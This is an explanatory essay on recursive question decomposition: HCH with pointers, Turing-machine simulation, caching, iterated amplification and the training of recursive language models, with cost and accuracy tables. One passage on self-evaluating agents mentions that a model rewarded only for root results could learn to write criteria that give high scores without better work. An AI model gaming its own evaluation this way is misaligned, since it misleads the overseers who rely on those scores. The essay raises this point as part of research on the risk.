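The dollar signs follow the notation of Ought's Patchwork. A *locked* pointer appears as `$3`, and an *unlocked* one appears in brackets with its contents. People see their own question and subquestions from the start, but the answers are locked. Each subquestion also has a second locked pointer, to the workspace where its answer was worked out, so that people can check how it was reached.

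### Pointers to agents

Strong HCH also allows pointers to agents, so a person can ask follow-up questions. In Ought's notation, she creates an agent and gets the pointer @1. When she sends it a question, she gets an answer and a new pointer, @2, to the agent as it is after that exchange. The agent remembers the first question only if she sends her follow-up to @2 rather than @1. Neither pointer changes, so she can send two different follow-ups to @2 without one affecting the other. Nobody can reset a human to an earlier state, so with real participants Ought would give each message to a different person, who relies on the notes in the workspace.

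Asking the same agent a follow-up question can take far fewer calls than starting a new agent. For example, an agent might answer a subquestion using a subtree of 156 calls, and the parent might then need to know which document the answer came from. If the document is named in the agent's notes, the follow-up takes one call. A new agent might have to repeat much of the search.

This convenience can also undermine the decomposition. A person could send every question to the same agent, whose history would grow with each message. That agent would end up thinking for a long time, but HCH was supposed to consist of short, separate steps.

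### Simulating a computer with strong HCH

Weak HCH simulates a Turing machine by asking about individual cells of the tape, because the whole tape may not fit in a message. Strong HCH can keep the tape behind pointers. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* represents it as two linked lists that start at the machine's head, one running left and one running right. Each question contains the original problem, the machine's state, the symbol under the head and a pointer to each list. One step could look like this:

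```
question:   state A, symbol 0, left $1, right $2
rule:       in state A on symbol 0, write 1, move right, go to state B
open $2:    [$2: symbol 1, rest $3]
ask:        state B, symbol 1, left [symbol 1, rest $1], right $3
```

The person opens one pointer and adds one cell, which is equally easy however long the tape is. (Links that lead away from the head are enough, though Hubinger describes the lists as doubly linked.) When the machine halts, the last person replies "accept" or "reject", and everyone above passes the reply up.

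Each step needs one subcall, so T steps take an unbranched chain of about T calls. The table compares this with weak HCH, and its counts exclude the call that receives the original question.

| Steps simulated | Weak HCH without a cache, at most | Weak HCH with a cache, at most | Strong HCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13,859 | 121 | 10 |
| 20 | 93,222,357 | 441 | 20 |
| 50 | about 2.8 × 10^19 | 2,601 | 50 |

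With pointers, the 20-step simulation costs $1.28 at 6.4 cents a call, compared with $28 for weak HCH with a cache. Weak HCH branches because it has to reconstruct the tape from earlier steps, and pointers make this reconstruction unnecessary.

The number of calls still grows with the length of the computation. A million steps require a million calls, which cost $800 on Claude Haiku 5.5. The calls still take about eight months, as with weak HCH.

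The chain can run as a loop instead of a deep recursion. Each person only passes on the reply from below, so a program can end each call as soon as it has written the next question. The loop then runs under any depth limit. Ought notes that pointers combined with iteration are enough for any computation. A program that needs depth only to remember intermediate results can therefore store them behind pointers instead.

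A mistake at any step affects all the steps after it. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a ten-step chain is entirely right 90% of the time, a 100-step chain 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step chain almost never. Yang and colleagues point out that a single long chain of thought has the same problem, and that recursion at least discards a subcall's reasoning, so errors there don't affect other branches. That helps little in this simulation, which has no other branches and leaves a wrong symbol on the tape.

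Taking three votes on each step raises the chance that the 1,000-step chain is right to 74%, but requires 3,000 calls. To count the votes, the program has to recognize when two pointers lead to identical data. Ought's Patchwork does this by giving identical data the same address.

### Reconciling the complexity results

Hubinger's constructions give the human strategies under which an ideal model always answers correctly. Weak HCH has such a strategy for every exponential-time problem, and strong HCH has one for every *decidable* problem, meaning a problem for which some machine always halts with the right yes-or-no answer. The human may be unable to check the answer herself. The next section considers what happens when the model isn't ideal.

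Strong HCH also requires less knowledge about the machine. The human only has to know that the machine eventually halts, at which point the chain ends, whereas in weak HCH she has to name a step by which it will have halted.

This does not contradict the theorem by Yang and colleagues that recursive systems whose calls each store at most L symbols can solve only problems that take at most exponential time in L, however deep the recursion. Their argument relies on L symbols being able to spell out only a limited number of different questions. With pointers, the same short text can stand for an unlimited number of questions. For example, the two pointers in "state B, symbol 1, left $1, right $3" can refer to any tape.

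Both results hold because they count storage differently. Yang and colleagues count a call's working text and any question or answer it currently holds, but not the internal work of a tool. If the data behind a pointer counts as part of the question, L is as large as the tape, and the theorem allows correspondingly longer computations. If the data sits in an outside store, L stays small, but the store is then a tool. The theorem guarantees the exponential limit only if each tool can run in exponential time with roughly L symbols of memory, and a store holding a very long tape needs more. The tools in the theorem also always return the same output for the same text, whereas a store's contents change as calls add to it. Strong HCH's extra power therefore comes from memory that doesn't count toward any call's limit.

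Real pointers take up some space, because a larger store needs longer addresses. Twenty bits can distinguish about a million cells, and 40 about a trillion. A strict limit on message length would therefore limit the size of the store, so no real system could solve every decidable problem, though a budget would run out long before the addresses did.

### Reusing an action for data that the call never opened

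Pointers also make caches more effective. If a call chose its action without opening a pointer, its choice can't have depended on what was behind it, so the program can repeat the action for any other contents. Ought illustrates this with the length of a list. Assuming that the program numbers the pointers afresh for each call, four stored actions are enough:

| What the call sees | What it does |
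|---|---|
| How long is $1? | Opens $1 |
| How long is [$1: item $2, rest $3]? | Asks "How long is $3?" |
| The same, with a locked answer $a1 | Replies "one more than $a1" |
| How long is [$1: empty]? | Replies "zero" |

Once a model has taken these four actions, the program can find the length of any list without calling the model again. A list of a million items takes about three million cache lookups, which use almost no compute. If the questions had contained the items as text, each question would have had a different cache key. However, the answer comes back as "one more than one more than ...", and turning it into an ordinary number takes further rules or a line of code.

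Calls can no longer share cached results when they have to read the text behind a pointer. In the refund example, each call opens a letter, so the letter becomes part of the cache key. The program can limit this by asking a separate question, "Does $2 mention a refund?", and leaving the letter unopened in all other calls. It can then handle the list from the cache and use the model only to read letters. That still takes a million calls, but each is shorter because it no longer has to open the list or ask about the rest of it.

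Christiano's *meta-execution*, which Ought also describes, takes this much further. It hides even the question behind pointers, so a person might see only "the word that starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5". More situations then look alike, so more cached answers can be reused. It may also protect people from text that would mislead anyone who read it whole, such as cousin_it's brainwashing answer. But every decision becomes its own call tree.

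### The Affable test

Ought tested the limits of this kind of reuse with Affable, a successor to Patchwork that Derek Elkins wrote in Haskell. The task was to evaluate expressions in the *lambda calculus*, a minimal function notation that can express any computation. The function λx.x returns its input, and λx.λy.x takes two inputs and returns the first. Writing an input after a function applies the function to it, so (λx.x)(λy.y) evaluates to λy.y, and (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z) evaluates to λw.w.

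Elkins asked "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for these two expressions and worked through the answers by hand. He followed the steps of a CEK machine, a standard procedure that tracks the current expression, the values of its variables and what to do with the result. After that, the stored actions could evaluate every lambda expression without human input, including exponentiation with numbers written as functions. They also handled expressions that loop forever, which is a reason to give an unattended program a budget. Elkins checked the result by exporting the stored actions as Haskell code and reading it.

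Two examples can be enough because the lambda calculus has only three kinds of expression: variables, functions and applications of a function to an input. The first example contains all three. The second probably added a case where the needed variable isn't the most recent one, since evaluating x there means looking past y. Each example involved many smaller questions, so Elkins took more than two actions, but in only a few different situations.

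The lambda calculus is a formal system, so the next step depends only on the form of an expression, whereas ordinary questions depend on meaning. To judge whether a narrator is lying, someone has to open the chapter and understand it, and their work on one chapter is little help in deciding what to do for the next. The reading questions in Ought's Mosaic sessions were of this kind. For formal tasks, a program that writes and runs code can usually get the same benefit more directly.

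### Pointers in working systems

The recursive language model holds its prompt in a variable, which Zhang and colleagues call a "symbolic handle". This variable is a pointer that code can open in many places within a single turn. The model can also keep answers in variables, so its final output can be longer than the context window.

With a depth limit of 1, only the root call works with a pointer, because the code pastes the chosen text into each subcall's prompt. Subcalls can work with pointers only if the limit is higher.

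Zhang and colleagues also tested two versions of the coding agent OpenCode, one with the prompt in the model's context and one with the prompt in a file. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of passing a pointer.

| Model | Where the prompt was | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | In the context | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | In a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
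| Qwen3-Coder | In the context | 12.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | In a file | 40.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 2.1 |

Moving the prompt to a file helped most on CodeQA and BrowseComp+, where some or all of the prompts exceeded the context window. On BrowseComp+, GPT-5 with a file did slightly better than the recursive language model at any depth, so searching through documents may require little more than a pointer. On OOLONG-Pairs, the file barely helped, while the recursive model scored 58.0 at depth 1, so that task requires more than access to the text.

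Pointers can also pass data between tools without the model reading it. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (Labate, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) wrapped each tool in code that stores a large output and returns a short path to it. If the model later gives that path to another tool, the code fetches the data before the tool runs. One task was to find molecules similar to a given one. The first tool described the molecule with a grid of 2,097,152 numbers, and the second compared that grid with others. With pointers, the task took an average of 1,234 tokens and 34 seconds over 50 runs. Without them it failed, because including the grid would have brought the total to an estimated 20.8 million tokens.

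The method also saved tokens when the data would have fit in the context window. Extracting the ingredients from a product safety sheet took 842 tokens instead of 6,411, and 11 seconds instead of 43. However, Labate and colleagues' agent can't yet open selected parts of a stored result, so the method suits data that the model only has to forward.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) says that agent programs mostly still copy data as text at every interface, and describes a system that instead gives the model references to live Python objects. *Memex(RL)* (2026) applies pointers to an agent's own history. It moves old tool outputs and reasoning into a store and leaves an indexed summary in the context, so the agent can recover the exact text that a summary alone would lose.

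### What it costs to open a pointer, or not to

Like opening a lazy subquestion, opening a pointer usually costs an extra turn that rereads the history. Suppose the history is h tokens long, the text behind the pointer has k tokens, and the call will need it with probability p. Including the text from the start costs k input tokens, while a pointer costs p × (h + k) on average. Including the text is therefore cheaper if

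k < h × p / (1 − p)

With a history of 3,000 tokens and a 50% chance of needing the text, the program should include the text instead of a pointer if it is shorter than 3,000 tokens. If the chance is 10%, the threshold falls to about 330 tokens. Prompt caching makes rereading the history cheaper, which favors pointers.

*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) found that passing pointers was more accurate but slower than copying data as text. Its system, Nightjar, lets a prompt inside a Python program work directly on the program's variables and objects. On 25 test programs with Claude Sonnet 4, Nightjar passed 85% of the checks and took 25.9 seconds on average, while versions that copied the data in and out as text passed 78% and took 8.0 seconds. With GPT-4.1, Nightjar passed 78% and took 19.6 seconds, while the text versions passed 74% and took 4.5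 seconds.

One example, updating a graph of which papers cite which, suggests why accuracy can improve. The copying version required the model to write out the entire new graph, which gave it many chances to make a mistake. That version passed 33% of the time. Nightjar changed only the relevant entry and passed 83% of the time, but took 77 seconds instead of 31.

An early version of Nightjar made a separate request for each variable or object. Cheng and colleagues then let the model run code that handles several at once, and loaded the values of the prompt's variables at the start. Together with caching, these changes roughly halved the running time. Loading values early adds tokens for any variables the model would not have opened.

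Nightjar's prompts can also change an object that other parts of the program are using. Ought's design prevents this by keeping the data behind a pointer fixed. If the data could change, one call could affect another in a distant part of the tree, and it would be hard to say what a helpful answer to a question would be. Fixed data also keeps cached answers valid.

The other risk is that a call misses a mistake in an answer it hasn't read. Suppose the museum's program requests the donor's contract, gets the locked answer `$a1`, and passes a second subcall the question "Does $a1 allow foreign loans?" If the first subcall returned the contract for a different painting, the parent can't detect the mistake because it never read the contract. The second subcall does read it, but can't detect the mismatch because its question doesn't mention the painting. Writing "Does $a1, the contract for the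 Vermeer, allow foreign loans?" would let it catch the error.

A program can also attach a short description to each pointer, as the recursive language model does with the length and first characters of its prompt. Ordinary code can check simple properties without calling a model, such as whether a value that should be a list is one. These checks matter most when the program reuses stored actions, because an action that a model chose without reading the value will run on every later value, including those that would have made the model stop if it had read them.

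## Training a model to answer in place of a subtree

Caching, lazy evaluation and pointers reduce the computation a call tree needs, but a program still has to run at least part of the tree for each new question. *Iterated amplification* runs small trees in advance and trains a model on their answers, so that one call can later replace a subtree. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method and tests it on small problems.

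A simple version starts with a model that answers without help and repeats three steps:

1. For each of many training questions, a coordinator asks b subquestions.
2. The current model answers each subquestion in one call, and the coordinator combines the answers.
3. Training teaches the model to give the combined answer directly.

After one round, the model imitates a tree of depth 1. For example, it might have learned to answer 300 × 5019 in one call from examples that split such products into parts like 3 × 5000 and 3 × 19. In the second round, the coordinator calls it on 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, and the sum of the results becomes the training answer for 351 × 5019. That answer matches the output of a tree of depth 2, although only one level of subcalls ran. After d rounds, the model imitates a tree of depth d, and each training example still takes only b + 1 calls.

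In the 2018 version, the coordinator is a person or a model that imitates one, and the steps run continuously instead of in separate rounds.

### When training costs less than running the tree

If b = 5, the tree has a depth of 4, and each round uses 10,000 examples, producing the examples for four rounds takes 4 × 10,000 × 6 = 240,000 calls. Producing 10,000 examples from complete trees would take 7.81 million. In the 2018 experiments, training took about as much computation as producing the examples. At that ratio, the total is equivalent to 480,000 calls, or $30,720 at 6.4 cents each.

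Each later use takes one call instead of 781. With E examples per round and N calls in the full tree, training breaks even after

2 × E × d × (b + 1) / (N − 1) = 480,000 / 780

or about 616 uses.

| Depth (b = 5) | Calls in the tree | Training cost in calls | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 120,000 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 31 | 240,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 781 | 480,000 | 616 |
| 6 | 19,531 | 720,000 | 37 |

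The computation needed for training grows in proportion to depth, while the tree grows exponentially, so training is hardest to justify at depth 1, a common default in working systems. The main unknown is how many examples training needs. At a million per round, the depth-4 case breaks even only after about 61,500 uses. Training should also be compared with the tree as it would really run. If a cache with a 50% hit rate has already cut the 781 calls to 64, training with 10,000 examples per round takes about 7,600 uses to break even.

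Training doesn't have to replace the whole tree. After one round, the model can stand in for every subtree of depth 1, and since most calls are at the bottom, this alone reduces 781 calls to 156. Each further round costs the same and saves less:

| Round | Calls left per root question | Calls this round saves | Uses before this round pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | 625 | 192 |
| 2 | 31 | 125 | 960 |
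| 3 | 6 | 25 | 4,800 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 24,000 |

Someone who expects 2,000 root questions should therefore stop after two rounds and run the top of the tree normally.

### Compared with a cache

Christiano and colleagues describe closely related methods as dynamic programming in which neural networks replace lookup tables. Unlike a cache, a trained model can answer questions that nobody has asked before. The question "Does the narrator lie in this chapter?" misses the cache for every new chapter, but a model trained on enough chapters might answer it in one call.

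The trained model's answers are approximate and hard to correct. A program can find a wrong cache entry, delete it and trace the answers that relied on it, but a trained model has no such entry, and further training to fix one answer may change others. Its direct answers also come without subanswers that someone could check. Christiano and colleagues expect the model's procedure to differ from the tree's in general, and they count this as an advantage because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But HCH appealed to alignment researchers partly because a person takes every step with care, and the trained model may skip those steps.

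### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five problems with known answers and used a fixed program as the coordinator. They trained a second model to imitate the program's choices so that they could consult the program less often. The last column shows how many times they still had to consult it.

| Task | How the coordinator splits a question | Times consulted |
|---|---|---|
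| Find where an item ends up after k repeats of a shuffle | Asks about half as many repeats, twice | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Asks for the values of those variables | 6,000 |
| Find the label shared by a connected group of points | Asks for a point nearer the label, then for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Asks for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
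| Add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fills the first blank with 0 and with 1, then adds | 10,000 |

Problem sizes grew from 8 to 64 as the model improved. For comparison, the team trained another model directly on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks, training at worst modestly more slowly than the comparison model and using about twice as much computation per question. Producing one example took 3 to 10 calls to each of amplification's two models, but training used each example about ten times. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only thousands of examples of how to split a question.

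In one task, training uses a split that a call tree can't. To find the first step of a path, the coordinator begins by asking for the first step of the same path. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking for a random neighbor or by repeating the question, and keeps whichever is closer to the goal. A call tree would never finish, because answering the question requires asking it again. In training, the coordinator gets the model's current guess and returns a slightly better one.

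Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that people can split real problems well. They also chose training questions that already covered every subquestion the coordinator would ask. For a language model, a developer would have to collect questions from every level of real trees, because a model trained only on root questions may never learn to answer the subquestions below them.

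### How errors build up, and how to find them

Training reduces the compute needed to produce the tree's answers but doesn't by itself make them more reliable. Suppose the coordinator and the untrained model each make a mistake 1% of the time, and one wrong subanswer makes the result wrong. If the model learns its training answers perfectly, its accuracy is 94% after one round, 73% after two, 21% after three and 0.04% after four. The accuracy after four rounds is the same as that of the full tree with one call per question.

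In practice, training adds errors. In the shuffle task, the model was always less accurate than the coordinator it was learning from, and the coordinator at each depth was slightly less accurate than the model one level down. Training can also remove errors. If the coordinator's mistakes are random and the right answer is the most common one, the model may learn the right answer, but it will also learn any mistake that recurs.

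In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model creates its own training answers for slightly longer problems in each round. Errors in its answers to problems with n digits carry over to those with n + 1, and without filtering or correction, training eventually collapses. The paper describes this worst outcome as an "error avalanche".

Voting protects accuracy with relatively few extra calls here because it happens only while producing examples. In the first round, each example needs three votes on each of five subanswers and three on the combined answer, or 18 calls. Later rounds need only 8 calls per example, because the model has already learned the voted answers. With 10,000 examples per round, all four rounds take 420,000 calls, compared with 240,000 without voting, and on the assumptions above the final accuracy rises from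 0.04% to 79%. Seven votes would take 780,000 calls and reach 99.97%.

Spot checks can show whether this works in practice. In the smallest check, the coordinator answers a question again with the current model's help, which takes six calls. This reveals answers the model failed to learn, but not inherited mistakes, because the same wrong subanswers can lead to the same wrong result. To find those, the program has to run a fresh subtree in which the *original* model answers every question and nothing comes from the cache.

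After four rounds, a fresh subtree takes 781 calls, so 100 checks cost about $5,000, a sixth of the training bill. Checking after each earlier round is cheaper and shows which round introduced the errors. Running 100 checks after each of the first three rounds takes 19,300 calls in total, or about $1,235. If the model agrees with the fresh trees in 98 of 100 cases after the first round but only 80 after the second, there is no point in starting a third.

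Fresh trees make mistakes too, so they also need voting, and someone should look at a sample of the disagreements. The sample should come from questions the model receives in use, not from its training set.

### Training a model to recurse better

Iterated amplification is meant to make the subcalls unnecessary. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has the same goal, and trains a single model to reproduce the reasoning of several models that debate each other. Most recent work on recursive models instead keeps the subcalls and trains the model to use them well. The model may then waste fewer calls, but a full tree still grows exponentially with depth.

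Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model that struggled with the recursive method. They recorded 2,250 runs of the much larger Qwen3-Coder on 750 tasks, with Qwen3-8B answering the subcalls. After they removed runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, 1,072 remained. They trained only on the root's turns, reasoning that a subcall is much like an ordinary request and that the hard part is learning to run the session. They also had to repair the recordings, because the larger model had misused the command for returning a final answer in 16% of turns and the command for returning a variable in 13%.

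The trained model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, improved on the original by a median of 28.3% across the four benchmarks from the depth tests, although it was trained on unrelated tasks. Its runs also cost much less and were more than three times as fast, because it made better decisions and fewer mistakes. Training took 48 hours on an H100, a processor for AI work, which would cost about $150 at $3 an hour. Making the recordings probably cost more. At Qwen3-Coder's average of $0.85 per run on those benchmarks, 2,250 runs would cost about $1,900, though the cheaper subcalls would have reduced the total.

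Prepared answers can also reduce the number of real subcalls needed to produce training data. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a newer model, RLM-27B, mainly on 8,015 recorded root runs on invented tasks. They used prepared answers in place of the subcalls for three of the eight kinds of task. A root model only has to learn what to ask and what to do with the replies, so it doesn't matter during training whether a real model wrote them. The table gives averages over eight difficult benchmarks.

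| Per run | Before training | RLM-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 46.1 | 58.5 |
| Turns | 18.4 | 6.5 |
| Share of runs with any subcalls | 43.2% | 97.4% |
| Number of subcalls | 87.3 | 98.5 |
| Input tokens, root and subcalls | 706,000 | 320,000 |
| Output tokens, root and subcalls | 15,000 | 65,000 |

RLM-27B processes about half as many tokens, but the cost falls by less because it writes more than four times as much. If output costs five times as much as input, as it does for Claude Fable 5.2, the bill falls by only 17%. The team had Claude Opus 5.5 design the invented tasks after studying separate examples from each benchmark, so a developer who wants a similar gain in accuracy on a new kind of task should expect to repeat that work.

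The same team tested deeper recursion with chains of four tasks, each of which the model had to solve to unlock the next. RLM-27B solved individual tasks 97.5% of the time, but completed only 55.2% of the chains when it worked through them in one session. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a subcall lowered this to 47.2%, while training on examples of handovers raised the completion rate to 77.5% at depth 3. Training the original model on handovers alone lowered its completion rate from 19.3% to 9.9%, so this training helped only the model that could already solve the individual tasks. Each session makes one handover, so the tree is a chain of four sessions and its cost grows only in proportion to depth.

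Training every call in a tree requires a way to score each one. A program can often check the root's answer, but nobody has a correct answer for a subquestion that the model invented, and paying a judge to assess every call is expensive. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the parent writes weighted success criteria before each subcall starts, and the same model later scores the result against them. Only training the model to write criteria requires an outside check, which tests whether the criteria rank successful attempts above failed ones. If the model were instead rewarded for the root result, it could learn to write criteria that give high scores without better work. The method beat earlier recursive training methods, including *Recursive Agent Optimization*, by an average of 5.4 points on one benchmark and 13.1 on another.

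### Problems longer than the training examples

Keeping the subcalls can matter most when the questions are larger than those in the training data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* tested this with two small networks that learned to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each number. One network wrote the whole calculation as a single text, and the other worked recursively. Both trained on the same expressions, whose full calculations had at most 595 tokens.

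| Length of the calculation, relative to the training limit | Single text | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Guessing among the ten possible digits would score about 10%. The recursive network's score drops in the last row partly because some individual contexts were longer than any in training. Without those cases, it scored 85.0%.

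Yang and colleagues ran six more tests to measure how often the single-text network relies on shortcuts. After learning to copy an intermediate result, the network still did so in 92.7% of the test problems where copying gave the wrong answer. It scored 0.3% to 14.7% across the six tests, while the recursive network scored 86.0% to 99.7%.

The single-text network still wrote out every step, so this does not directly test a model that gives only the final answer. But such a model could learn the same kind of shortcuts, and its short answers would show fewer signs of them. This is another reason to train a model only for the lower levels, where the questions stay about the same size, and to use real subcalls at the top, where the questions grow.

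### Proofs about ideal models

Hubinger's results on weak and strong HCH assume a trained model that gives the optimal answer to every question. The objection under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* was that physical machines can't solve problems outside P, so safety arguments about optimal models don't cover the models people can build.

The premise about physical machines is too strong. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary computers can run algorithms for problems outside P, and that the difficulty is how fast the running time grows with input size. The argument still holds for a model that does a limited amount of work per call, because such a model can't be right on every input to an exponential-time problem, however long it is trained. The commenter who raised the objection noted that it relied on an unproved assumption about complexity classes. Hubinger's later result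 for weak HCH doesn't need that assumption, because some exponential-time problems are provably outside P.

The objection also limits how much computation training can save. In the proofs, the human gets the model's answers, and the computation behind them isn't counted. Training can replace an exponential tree with a single short call only where the tree does avoidable work, such as recomputing the same thing or taking a long route to a simple pattern.

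The commenter who still thought the ideal case was worth studying trusts a learning algorithm more if it provably reaches the best behavior with unlimited data and computation, even though no one has either. Hubinger described the proofs as "something like analogies" that indicate how powerful each proposal is in theory.

A result about an optimal model is a less reliable guide to a nearly optimal one when the answer relies on more steps. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a simulation of 20 steps is entirely right 98% of the time, so the ideal result is a good guide. The chance falls to 37% with 1,000 steps and practically zero with 10,000. Hubinger's proofs require the model to be right at every step of far longer computations, so they don't justify trusting a trained model's answers to questions that need such computations. A negative result would apply to trained models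 more readily. If even an optimal model would answer wrongly under some training scheme, training a model closer to that optimum wouldn't help.
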